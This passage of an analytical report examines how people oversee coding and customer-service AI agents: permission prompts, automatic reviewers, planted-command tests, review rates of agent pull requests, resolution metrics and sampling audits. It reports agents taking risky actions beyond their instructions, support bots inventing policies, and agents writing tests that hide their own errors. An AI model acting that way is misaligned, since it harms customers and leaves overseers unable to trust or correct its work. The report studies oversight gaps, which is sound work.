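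Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells an agent that gets more done with fewer pauses, but the argument has some merit. People who approve actions without reading them lose little by giving up approval, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. The increase in interruptions is also evidence against the most worrying explanation, that experienced users turn on auto-approve and stop paying attention. If most of them had done that, interruptions should have fallen.

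It is less clear that individual users changed their behavior. The figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study appeared in February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who were uncomfortable letting an agent run unattended may have used it less and never reached that number. If so, some of the increase in auto-approve would come from cautious users dropping out of the comparison. The two trends may also come from different sessions. An experienced user might interrupt mostly in sessions where she approves each action, and rarely check those that run on auto-approve.

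Even if every interruption corrects an error, users who interrupt more don't necessarily catch a larger share of errors. Suppose a new user gives the agent easy work, and it makes an error in six of 100 turns. She interrupts five times, catching 83% of the errors. An experienced user gives it harder work, and it makes an error in 30 of 100 turns. He interrupts nine times, catching 30% of the errors. These error rates are invented, but the interruption rates are Anthropic's, and Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on more challenging tasks.

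But many interruptions have nothing to do with errors. In a sample of 500,000, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32%. Another 17% came from users who found Claude slow, stuck or excessive, and 7% from users who already had enough help to continue on their own. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they do so to supply context or a correction in about 3% of turns. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives more weight to the small absolute change and concludes that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

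An experienced user's turn may also contain more work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each prompt set off about 10 actions on average, with about five when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and 12 when the user seemed to be an expert. Expertise at a task isn't the same as experience with Claude Code, so the two studies can be combined only roughly. If new users interrupt 5% of turns and each turn has five actions, they interrupt once per 100 actions. If experienced users interrupt 9% of turns and each turn has 12 actions, they interrupt about 0.75 times per 100 actions. The increase in interruptions could therefore disappear when measured per action.

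Turn length matters for the same reason. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, which a user can easily watch. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. If nobody interrupts a turn that long, the records don't show whether anyone was watching.

Claude also stops on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic considers these pauses an important form of oversight. They let a person change the result, but only when the model recognizes that it is unsure, so an agent that leaves out a refund amount by mistake would not stop to ask about it.

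### Whether attentive users catch the errors

Anthropic's records best support its argument in sessions that ran into trouble, such as a failed test or repeated attempts at the same thing. After adjusting for the type and value of the work, Anthropic found that 15% of these sessions ended in verified success when the user seemed to be an expert, compared with 4% for novices. Verified success means that a model judged the session successful and found firm evidence, such as passing tests or the user's own confirmation. Knowledgeable users may well be better at getting an agent back on track, but a session can still count as a verified success if the code contains an error that neither the tests nor the user noticed.

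*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examined 71 cases in which participants supervised an agent on a programming task with a defect that caused no obvious failure. In one task, they had to notice that the refund logic was wrong, correct it and verify the new version. Participants did better in the study's second round, which fits Anthropic's view that users develop better instincts with practice. But oversight sometimes failed even when the evidence revealed the defect.

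Interviews suggest that watching an agent live is only part of how experienced developers oversee it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used agents at least weekly, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. These developers set limits before giving the agent a task, planned the work with it, monitored it as it ran and reviewed the result afterward. Usage records would show an interruption while the agent ran but could easily miss a careful review later. Anthropic's figures may therefore understate how much experienced users check.

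In the same interviews, however, developers found agents' code difficult to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers choose "efficient, not perfect, oversight". That may be sensible for a small internal tool, but a test can catch only the errors its author thought to test for, and an agent may have written the tests too. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), most developers found supervising agents demanding even when their overall workload had decreased. The paper proposes, as a hypothesis for further research, that this strain leads them to approve code they don't fully understand.

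Developers may also act differently from what they tell an interviewer. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites an eye-tracking study of developers reviewing code labeled as AI-generated. The developers looked at this code for longer but did not review it more thoroughly overall, and their behavior differed from their stated intentions. Time spent looking at an agent's work is therefore no better than the number of interruptions as a substitute for the catch rate.

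### Records since February 2026

Later records don't show whether monitoring has replaced approval. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts switched off. The February study's 20–40% range compared users by experience, while the 25% covers all interactive sessions and counts only the setting at the start, so the two figures don't show a rise or a fall. Both Anthropic studies of Claude Code sessions also leave out non-interactive use, in which no one types prompts as the agent works. Anthropic describes this use as a substantial share of activity, and live monitoring seems least likely there.

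Comparable records from other companies are scarce. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* also classifies coding agents by turn length and human involvement. Like Anthropic's analysis of turn length, it focuses on the longest turns, so it describes the most independent agents better than typical ones.

Future figures from Claude Code will be harder to interpret because Anthropic has changed the default. From August 14, 2026, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans use an automatic reviewer, a second AI system that allows or blocks each action in place of the user, unless the user or an administrator has chosen another setting. When a session ran without manual approval in February, someone had usually chosen to turn it off, but under the new default the user may simply never have opened the settings.

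## Permission prompts and code review for coding agents

People can check a coding agent's work at two points. While the agent works, the user can approve or reject its next action through a permission prompt. After the agent finishes, another developer can review the change before someone merges it into the company's shared code.

Permission prompts and code review catch different errors. Suppose an engineer at the online shop asks a coding agent to make the refund tool reject any call without an amount. The agent edits the tool, installs a missing software package and runs tests. A permission prompt lets the engineer stop it from installing the wrong package or testing refunds on the shop's real payment account. But Stripe expects amounts in cents, so if the code sends 40 for a $40 refund, the customer gets 40 cents. The engineer can't see this mistake in a prompt that shows only a command,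 such as "run the tests", but a reviewer who reads the code might notice it.

### Which actions reach the user

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asks users for approval less often than Claude Code did under its old default. It works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands. It needs approval only to go beyond those limits, for example to use the internet. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count from OpenAI's own use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed approval, so a user who read every prompt would review 7.2% of the agent's actions.

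Many users have chosen to see fewer prompts than the default. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with prompts switched off in June 2026, and Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) run without asking. Such a rule is fairly safe if it covers only a program that formats code. But 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% have rules that are nearly as broad because they allow running languages such as Python. Trębacz and colleagues report the same problem among OpenAI's own staff.

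Users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. Anthropic concludes that many people click through without reading, but a user who read every prompt carefully would also approve 97% if 97% of the requests were harmless. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. They may well read plans more closely than commands, but they can also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

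### The planted-command test

Anthropic directly measured how often people catch dangerous commands by planting them in permission prompts. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

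Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full results:

| | Automatic reviewer blocked it | Automatic reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers and the automatic reviewer had both checked every command, together they would have stopped 943 of the dangerous commands (89.6%), only six more than the automatic reviewer alone.

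Testers stopped about 17% of the planted dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one, so these figures compare different people rather than the same person over time. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers had reached 50 prompts. The drop is still what one would expect if people pay less attention as they see more prompts.

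The experiment has other limits. Anthropic paid for it and published the results in an announcement promoting the automatic reviewer. The testers worked in a test environment and had no code or customers of their own to protect, so a developer with access to a live database may be more careful. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, which should have made the task easier. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers rejected. The 13.6% is therefore a fairly precise result for these testers but an uncertain estimate for working developers. Developers would have to do more than six times as well as the testers to match the automatic reviewer's 89%.

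Users can't reject a command if no prompt appears. If a quarter of sessions run without prompts and users stop 13.6% of dangerous commands in the rest, they stop only about 10% of dangerous commands overall. This rough estimate assumes that dangerous commands are equally common in both kinds of session. Accounting for rules that let some commands skip the prompt would lower the figure further.

Anthropic also examined sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and used a model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic reviewer. But users chose their own setting, so part of the gap may come from differences in the work. The percentages also leave out sessions that weren't flagged. If the safety systems flagged 1% of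 manual sessions and 3% of automatic ones, for example, the automatic reviewer's advantage would disappear, because flagged sessions with serious harm would make up 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all automatic ones.

### Automatic reviewers

Claude Code's automatic reviewer, called auto mode, checks only some of the agent's actions. The agent can read files and edit code inside the project without a check, because developers can inspect and undo those edits later. A model decides whether most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, may run. If it blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval.

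When Anthropic made auto mode the default on August 14, 2026, it kept the mode opt-in for Enterprise customers so that their administrators had time to review the change. It planned to make auto mode their default within about a month. In an update on October 22, it was still promising to email Enterprise administrators before their default changed.

Codex has a similar feature, which users or administrators can turn on. In its documentation page *Auto-review*, OpenAI calls it a "reviewer swap" because only the reviewer changes and the sandbox keeps the same limits. In the example from Trębacz and colleagues, the automatic reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. The user therefore got three requests instead of 720, and the share of actions that reached a person fell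 from 7.2% to 0.03%. This fits OpenAI's statement that sessions stop for a person roughly 200 times less often.

OpenAI's reviewer approves about 99% of requests, slightly more than the 97% that people approve in Claude Code. In a test on artificial cases in which an agent took a risky action that went beyond its instructions, OpenAI's reviewer denied 90.3%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which the company's automatic reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases of this kind and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Because the test included only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could easily be 10 percentage points higher or lower.

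The 52 cases came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterward, so people had caught at least some of them. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode, although a substantial improvement for someone who has switched prompts off, is arguably a step backward for someone who carefully approves every action. The planted-command test suggests that few people are that careful. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. OpenAI likewise warns that its reviewer makes mistakes and doesn't guarantee security.

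With an automatic reviewer, people do more of their work before and after the agent runs. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company manages the agent internally. Administrators require Codex to stay in the sandbox, and they list the internet addresses it may or may not contact. Codex logs its actions and every approval decision. When security software reports something unusual, another AI agent reads the logs and passes its analysis to the security team. In Baum and Laux's terms, the security team is on the loop, but it may learn of a harmful action only after the action has taken effect.

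### How many changes merge without human review

A coding agent usually submits its finished code as a pull request, a proposed change that shows each added and deleted line. Automated tests run on it, reviewers can comment or approve, and then someone merges or closes it. GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, keeps a public record of these steps for open-source projects.

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular GitHub projects and found that a person took part in reviewing just 16% of them. Another 61% had no recorded review, and many others had reviews only from AI systems. But developers in these projects may be no more lenient with agents than with colleagues. In the projects where the researchers could compare the two, a person took part in reviewing 30% of agents'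 pull requests and 31% of people's.

These figures include pull requests that nobody merged, which matter less because their errors never reached the shared code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) looked at merged ones. In mid-2025, over half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for human-written code.

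However, this research's findings depend heavily on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent to write it. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida and Hou, 2026) similarly found that one developer usually oversaw the agent's work alone. That developer knows what the change is for, but may share the agent's misunderstanding. For example, an engineer who forgot that Stripe amounts are in cents could miss the same mistake in the agent's refund code.

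Some projects are stricter with agents than with people. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares pull requests from agents and people in five code repositories. An account other than the author's reviewed or commented on 89% of the agents' pull requests and 95% of the people's. Among pull requests that no other account had approved, 12% of the agents' were merged, compared with 61% of the people's. When a person's unapproved pull request was merged, its author had usually merged it.

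A review may also leave little trace. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports a manual check of 364 merged pull requests from agents. In 79.1% of them, reviewers had neither visibly asked for changes nor added their own. Some of those reviewers may have read the code and found it correct, while others may not have opened it. Comments aren't reliable evidence of review either, because in the projects Duma and colleagues compared, about a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as requests to fix formatting.

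Accounts that submit very large numbers of changes get the least review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examines public code from AI developers and other large organizations with AI projects. Among ordinary contributors, someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of merged pull requests with no detected AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with detected AI use, but this gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally. For 42 accounts that used automation tools to submit at least 300 changes in a quarter, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Their rate was already low before coding agents were common, so agents can't explain all of the difference between these accounts and ordinary contributors.

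Company data are much rarer because most firms keep their code and review history private. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records from one software company, which are shown in the last row of the table below.

| Source | Pull requests counted | Share with no human review |
|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues | Agents' pull requests in popular GitHub projects, merged or not | 84% |
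| Duma and colleagues | Pull requests in projects with both kinds, merged or not | 70% of agents', 69% of people's |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Agents' merged pull requests on GitHub | Over 50% in mid-2025, about 14% by early 2026 |
| Bodkin and colleagues | Merged pull requests in public AI projects, late 2025 to mid-2026 | About 20% without detected AI use, about 28% with it, over 70% at the peak for high-volume accounts |
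| He and colleagues | All pull requests at one company, most of them AI-written by the end | From 11% up to 32% by April 2026 |

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of the company that He and colleagues studied set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In April 2026, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025. The company labeled about 90% of them as written by AI.

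AI probably didn't cause the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and used coworkers' output in the same months to account for company-wide changes. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase. They consider the company an unusually favorable case because it didn't limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects.

The company's total number of pull requests grew even faster, to 3.1 times the earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%. If the company had started with 1,000 pull requests a month, the number reviewed by a person would have more than doubled, from 890 to about 2,110, while the number with no human review would have grown ninefold, from 110 to about 990.

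Many of the remaining human reviews also became less detailed. The share of pull requests that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%, while about half still got a human approval with no comment. Over the same period, the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%.

The developers don't seem to have singled out AI-written code for less review. In the study, pull requests labeled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as others by the same author in the same month. The share of changes reviewed by humans fell mainly because there was too much code for the reviewers. Late in the study, the company also began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. Even then, changes that got a human review with comments took longer than before. The slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, compared with about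 63 before the increase.

### What flat revert rates show

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier one broke something. If less human review had let through many more serious errors, the share of changes that developers reverted should have risen. At this company it declined slightly. The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed fairly steady, falling from 91% to 85%, but this is weak evidence of quality because merging no longer required the same human scrutiny.

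The revert rate is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but much weaker evidence that human review was unnecessary, partly because a fall in coverage may have only a small effect on the error rate. Suppose that 5% of changes contain an error and reviewers catch 30% of the errors they see. By the formula N × e × (1 − c × d), 367 errors per 10,000 changes get through at 89% coverage and 398 at 68%. If developers revert a tenth of these, reverts rise from about 37 to about 40 per 10,000 changes, which would be hard to distinguish from normal variation. Because the company now merges about three times as many changes, about 1,200 errors would get through for every 367 before, with little change in the revert rate.

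Developers often repair a faulty change instead of reverting it. He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold with AI use, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but the data don't show whether the fixes were for old bugs or new ones. To test whether AI-written code needed more repairs, the researchers looked at what developers did in the week after merging a change. Developers who had merged AI-written code were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. They were busier in general, so the extra fixes are not good evidence of worse code. However, the records didn't show whether a fix touched the same files as the earlier change, so the test could have missed a real difference.

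Someone also has to notice an error before they can revert or fix it. Customers will probably complain if they receive 40 cents instead of $40, but may not if they receive $80. Security weaknesses and code that is hard to maintain can go unnoticed for longer. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss such problems, and conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

### Merging on automated checks

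Some companies let agents run without permission prompts for individual actions but still review the resulting code. According to Anthropic's announcement, Adobe uses auto mode to build and check pricing and promotional pages, and Nuro runs research agents overnight. Engineers at both companies still receive finished pull requests for review.

Some developers at AI companies describe going further. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who says he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore". They also cite an AI adoption guide by Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, which places Anthropic at a stage where automatic reviews check the code and people step in only for exceptions. These are individual employees' accounts, not written company policies. They show that some developers rely on automated checks, but not how many changes either company merges unread.

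The automatic approvals at the company that He and colleagues studied are better documented, because they appear in the company's records. But the paper doesn't explain which changes qualified, which tests they had to pass or how the company would undo a bad change. The code-migration agent in Pan and colleagues' interviews is a clearer example of automated checks replacing human approval, since its changes merge once they pass the checks.

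Tests can be better than a tired reviewer at catching errors that someone has anticipated. A test of the shop's refund tool could request a $40 refund and check that the tool sends Stripe 4,000 cents. It would catch the mistake every time, however many changes the agent made that day. But if the agent also wrote the test, and again treated Stripe's amounts as dollars, the test would check for 40 and the faulty code would pass.

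Rollback, or restoring the previous version of the software, limits how long an error lasts. Once someone notices the 40-cent refunds, the shop can bring back the old tool, perhaps within minutes, and pay customers the rest. If the faulty tool has been refunding whole orders, rollback stops further overpayments but doesn't recover the money already paid. Tests and rollback are therefore a reasonable substitute for human review when errors show up quickly and are easy to undo, as with the layout of a web page, but a poor one for code that sends payments or deletes customer data.

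Neither permission prompts nor code review ensures that anyone at the company understands the code. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors check this by picking finished pieces of work at random and asking the people responsible to explain them without help from AI. If nobody could explain a piece of work, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it. If a share f of the work would fail this test, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)^n. When a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure. When only 5% would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits. The proposal is aimed at companies that use AI to develop more AI, and Bodkin and colleagues have not yet tried it.

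## Handoffs and later checks in customer service

Most human review in customer service happens when the AI agent hands a conversation to staff, or in an audit after the conversation has closed, because having a person check a reply before it is sent would keep the customer waiting. The agent's replies otherwise reach the customer within seconds, whereas a coding agent's changes usually wait in a pull request until someone merges them.

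### From the first message to closure

Suppose the customer with the broken lamp opens a chat with the online shop. *Autonomous Resolution*, a definition page from Intercom, which sells the service agent Fin, lists what the agent does if no employee steps in. The agent works out what the customer wants, gathers evidence (here the order and the delivery record), checks the shop's policy, takes any action needed and confirms with the customer that the problem is solved. It may change an address or issue a refund, usually up to a limit the shop has set.

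An employee takes over if the customer asks for a person, if a rule sends the case to staff (for instance, whenever a message mentions an injury), or if the agent's confidence in its answer is too low. Zendesk, which also sells customer service software, treats a session in its older web chat as unresolved if the customer starts a live chat, submits a contact form, requests a callback or says they still need help, or if the bot didn't understand the request. Four of these five signals come from the customer. Handoff is thus exception-only review in which customers flag many of the cases. The employee can read the whole conversation and correct what the agent said, but any refund the agent has issued is already being processed.

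Prior approval of every reply would eliminate most of the speed that companies want from these agents. The payments company Klarna claimed in early 2024 that its AI assistant had cut the time customers needed to settle a request from 11 minutes to under two, according to FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*. If a chat contains four replies and each waits two minutes for an approver, the customer waits eight minutes longer, which cancels nearly all of the nine-minute saving. A company could still require approval only for refunds, or for email, where customers don't expect an instant answer.

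### What counts as resolved

Companies publish these agents' resolution rate, the share of conversations counted as solved without staff, more often than any other figure about them. Vendors differ in what they count as solved, especially when a customer leaves without saying whether the answer helped.

Intercom counts two kinds of resolution for Fin. In a confirmed resolution, the customer writes something like "that helped". In an assumed resolution, the customer neither asks for a person nor says that the answer was wrong. A customer who gives up and closes the window therefore counts as resolved. Intercom also publishes a formula for the automation rate, the share of all support conversations that Fin resolves alone:

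automation rate = involvement rate × resolution rate.

In this invented example, the shop receives 1,000 conversations in a week, and Fin takes part in 800 of them. The customer thanks Fin in 200 of the 800 and leaves without objecting in another 300, and the remaining 300 go to staff. The first two groups count as resolved, so the resolution rate is 500 out of 800, or 62.5%, and the automation rate is 80% × 62.5% = 50%. If the shop counted only the 200 confirmed resolutions, its resolution rate would be 25%. Under Intercom's definition, the 800 exclude customers who ask for a person before asking a question, so the people who least want to talk to the agent don't lower its resolution rate.

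Zendesk adds a check by a second AI system. According to its *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, a chat counts as an automated resolution only after 72 hours of inactivity, and only if an AI evaluation has confirmed that the agent's response was relevant. In May 2024, a customer asked in the Zendesk forum thread *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!* why the count included users who had "just left" with their problem clearly unsolved.

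In 2026, Zendesk began to separate "contained" from "verified" resolutions. According to Robylon (2026), a competing vendor, the agent handles both kinds to completion, but a second language model confirms the outcome only for verified ones. Zendesk now charges only for verified resolutions. This removes some doubtful cases from the bill, although the customer apparently still doesn't have to confirm the outcome.

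In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, bosbeest (2025), a business customer of Intercom, reported that Intercom's AI agent, Fin, took part in 40 tickets over four weeks and marked 16 as resolved, a count he disputed. He also credited Intercom with no longer charging its $0.99 fee when a company's staff reply after Fin has treated a ticket as resolved. Intercom has since started charging for "outcomes", which occur when Fin completes an action it was set up to perform. An outcome can involve a human agent, so a company can't tell from its bill how many cases Fin handled alone.

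None of these definitions requires the answer to be true. The customer who receives $80 for a $40 lamp will probably write "thanks", which counts as a confirmed resolution. The agent's reply could also pass a relevance check, because the customer asked for a refund and the reply is about a refund. Intercom's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate* acknowledges that a conversation can count as resolved and still be a poor experience.

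### Published rates

Companies and analysts publish rates from 30% to 80%, but these describe very different things. *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk* (Nolan, 2025) reports the highest rate, from the coding-tool company Cursor. IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire* gives a figure for Ingka Group, which operates most Ikea stores. CallSphere, which sells AI voice agents, gives a rate for Fin, and Forrester's *Total Economic Impact* models what a composite company gains from Zendesk.

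| Agent or company | Rate | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor, December 2025 | About 80% | Support tickets from Cursor's own employees that it has automated |
| Fin, 2026, according to CallSphere | 67% | Conversations resolved, with customers who leave included |
| Klarna, early 2024 | Two-thirds | Chats the assistant handled in its first month |
| Ingka Group, reported in 2026 | About 47% | Customer enquiries the chatbot can handle |
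| bosbeest's company, May 2025 | 40% | Tickets involving Fin that it marked as resolved |
| Forrester's composite company | 30% | All inquiries, mostly simple ones such as order tracking |

Cursor's 80% figure is for an internal help desk, so it isn't evidence of how the company treats customers. The 67% figure comes from another vendor's marketing blog and is weak evidence even of what Intercom's customers achieve. The difficulty of the requests matters as much as the definition. As Intercom points out, resolving 85% of password resets differs from resolving 65% of all queries, including refunds.

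A high resolution rate implies that employees took over few of the agent's conversations while they were open. At a rate of 67%, they took over at most a third. The rate doesn't show how many of the remaining conversations someone read afterward.

### How many closed conversations a person reads

Companies rarely publish the share of conversations that their staff review. Marsh's *The Quantifiable Impact of Zendesk AI Solutions*, a report from the analyst firm Nucleus, comes closest. Marsh surveyed more than 30 Zendesk customers and found that the time they spent on quality review had fallen by 34%. Their staff may be reading the same number of conversations faster, or reading fewer. For example, a team that used to spend 100 hours a month on review, at six minutes per conversation, read 1,000 conversations. In 66 hours, it could still read 1,000 at about four minutes each, but only 660 at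 six.

Even a careful sampling audit can easily miss a rare fault. Suppose, with invented figures, that the shop has grown and its agent closes 32,500 conversations a month. An employee reads a random 2% of them, or 650. At four minutes each, this takes about 43 hours, roughly a week's work. Now suppose that the agent gives a false answer in one conversation per thousand, which affects about 32 customers a month. The chance that none of those conversations is in the sample is

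(1 − 0.001)^650 ≈ 0.52.

The audit is therefore slightly more likely to miss the fault than to include a case of it. After three monthly audits, the chance that none has included a case is 14%, and by then nearly 100 customers have had the false answer. If the auditor recognizes the answer as false only half the time, the chance of missing the fault in a given month rises to 72%. To have a 95% chance of including at least one case each month, she would have to read about 3,000 conversations, which would take 200 hours.

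### Automatic scores

Vendors offer automatic scoring because software can read every conversation. After each conversation, a language model grades the transcript, for example on whether the agent answered the question and how the customer seemed to feel. Zendesk has a language model verify every conversation flagged as resolved and claims that this ensures accuracy. Intercom's report on Fin includes a Customer Experience score, the escalation rate, and separate rates for assumed and confirmed resolutions.

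Scores can help staff choose what to read. Suppose that 325 of the 32,500 conversations (1%) contain an error, and that the scorer gives a low score to 80% of those but also to 5% of the correct ones. It then flags 260 conversations with errors and about 1,610 without. If the employee spends her week on 650 of the flagged conversations, she will read about 90 that contain errors, compared with six or seven if she had picked 650 at random from all the conversations.

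This works only for errors the scorer can detect. If the scorer has access only to the transcript, it can process the polite message about a refund for the broken lamp, but it has no record that the payment processor sent $80. If it checks answers against the same outdated help page that the agent used, it will give a wrong answer full marks. Such errors may be rarer among low-scoring conversations than in a random sample, so an employee who reads only flagged conversations may never see one.

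People therefore need to check the scorer. The shop could have employees grade a random sample of conversations without seeing the scores, then compare their grades with the scorer's. But a sample of 650 with six or seven errors is too small to show reliably whether the scorer misses 20% or 50% of them. The shop would have to combine several months of samples or plant conversations with known errors. Vendors describe this human review only loosely. Zendesk writes that AI verifies a good resolution, with human review "sometimes", which could mean one conversation in 10 or one in 10,000.

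### Two false answers that customers exposed

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the best-documented error. In November 2022, after a death in his family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already traveled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy did not allow applications after travel, and a page linked from the chatbot's answer gave the correct rule. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduction within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused it.

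Moffatt also phoned the airline on the day of the first booking, and an employee quoted a bereavement fare of about C$380 each way. There is no evidence that they discussed applying for that fare after the trip. A customer can thus speak to an employee without anyone reviewing what the chatbot has said. Almost three months after the call, another employee, to whom Moffatt had sent a screenshot, admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

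Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information and that Moffatt could have found the right rule elsewhere on the site. The tribunal rejected both arguments, seeing no reason why a customer should know that one part of a website was accurate and another was not. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The chatbot may not have been a modern AI agent. *A Word of Caution*, a commentary by the law firm McMillan, notes that the decision leaves unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. The review problem is the same either way, because the conversation probably looked successful until the customer asked for money.

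Cursor's support bot invented a company policy. In April 2025, Cursor began logging users out when they switched devices. Those who wrote to support got an email from "Sam" saying this was expected under a new login policy. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that the policy didn't exist and that Sam was a bot. Users compared notes on Reddit and the forum Hacker News, and some reportedly canceled their subscriptions. Michael Truell, Cursor's cofounder, apologized for an incorrect reply from a "front-line AI support bot" and said the company was investigating whether a security change had caused the logouts.

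Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* quotes Truell as saying that Cursor now labels AI replies to support emails and has refunded the user who raised the problem. The company kept AI as the "first filter" for email. A label warns customers to be skeptical, but it doesn't require an employee to check the bot's replies for invented policies before they are sent.

Cursor's support engineers also use AI in their own work. Fisher and Hudson write in *How technical support at Cursor uses Cursor* that over 75% of support interactions now run through the company's coding tool, which engineers use to search code, logs and past conversations. They estimate that each engineer gets through five to 10 times as much work. Unlike the bot that answered as Sam, this arrangement keeps an engineer in the investigation, but an engineer who handles five times as many cases has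 less time to check each one.

### Companies that brought people back

Klarna, the usual example of a company that replaced service staff with AI and then changed its mind, changed less than many headlines suggested. When it launched its AI assistant, it claimed that the assistant did the work of 700 human agents, matched them on customer satisfaction and reduced repeat inquiries by 25%. In May 2025, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that this had lowered quality. The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), which carries the interview, reports that he wanted customers always to be able to reach a person.

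Klarna's new program started with two employees. The company hoped that remote workers like them would eventually replace the few thousand human agents it already paid through outsourcing companies, so the plan was partly to replace some human agents with others. The program strengthened only one kind of review, the handoff to a human when a customer asks for one. Goldman quotes a security company's chief executive who blames Klarna's change of course on complaints about made-up answers, but Siemiatkowski's own explanation was about cost and quality in general.

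Klarna has continued to expand its use of AI. By November 2025, its assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, according to company figures reported by CX Dive. Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030* reports that in early 2026 Siemiatkowski expected the workforce to fall from about 3,000 to under 2,000 by 2030. He expected to keep jobs that involve relationships with retailers and business partners because they need "human connection." But IBTimes UK reports that Klarna has resumed hiring service staff for complex cases.

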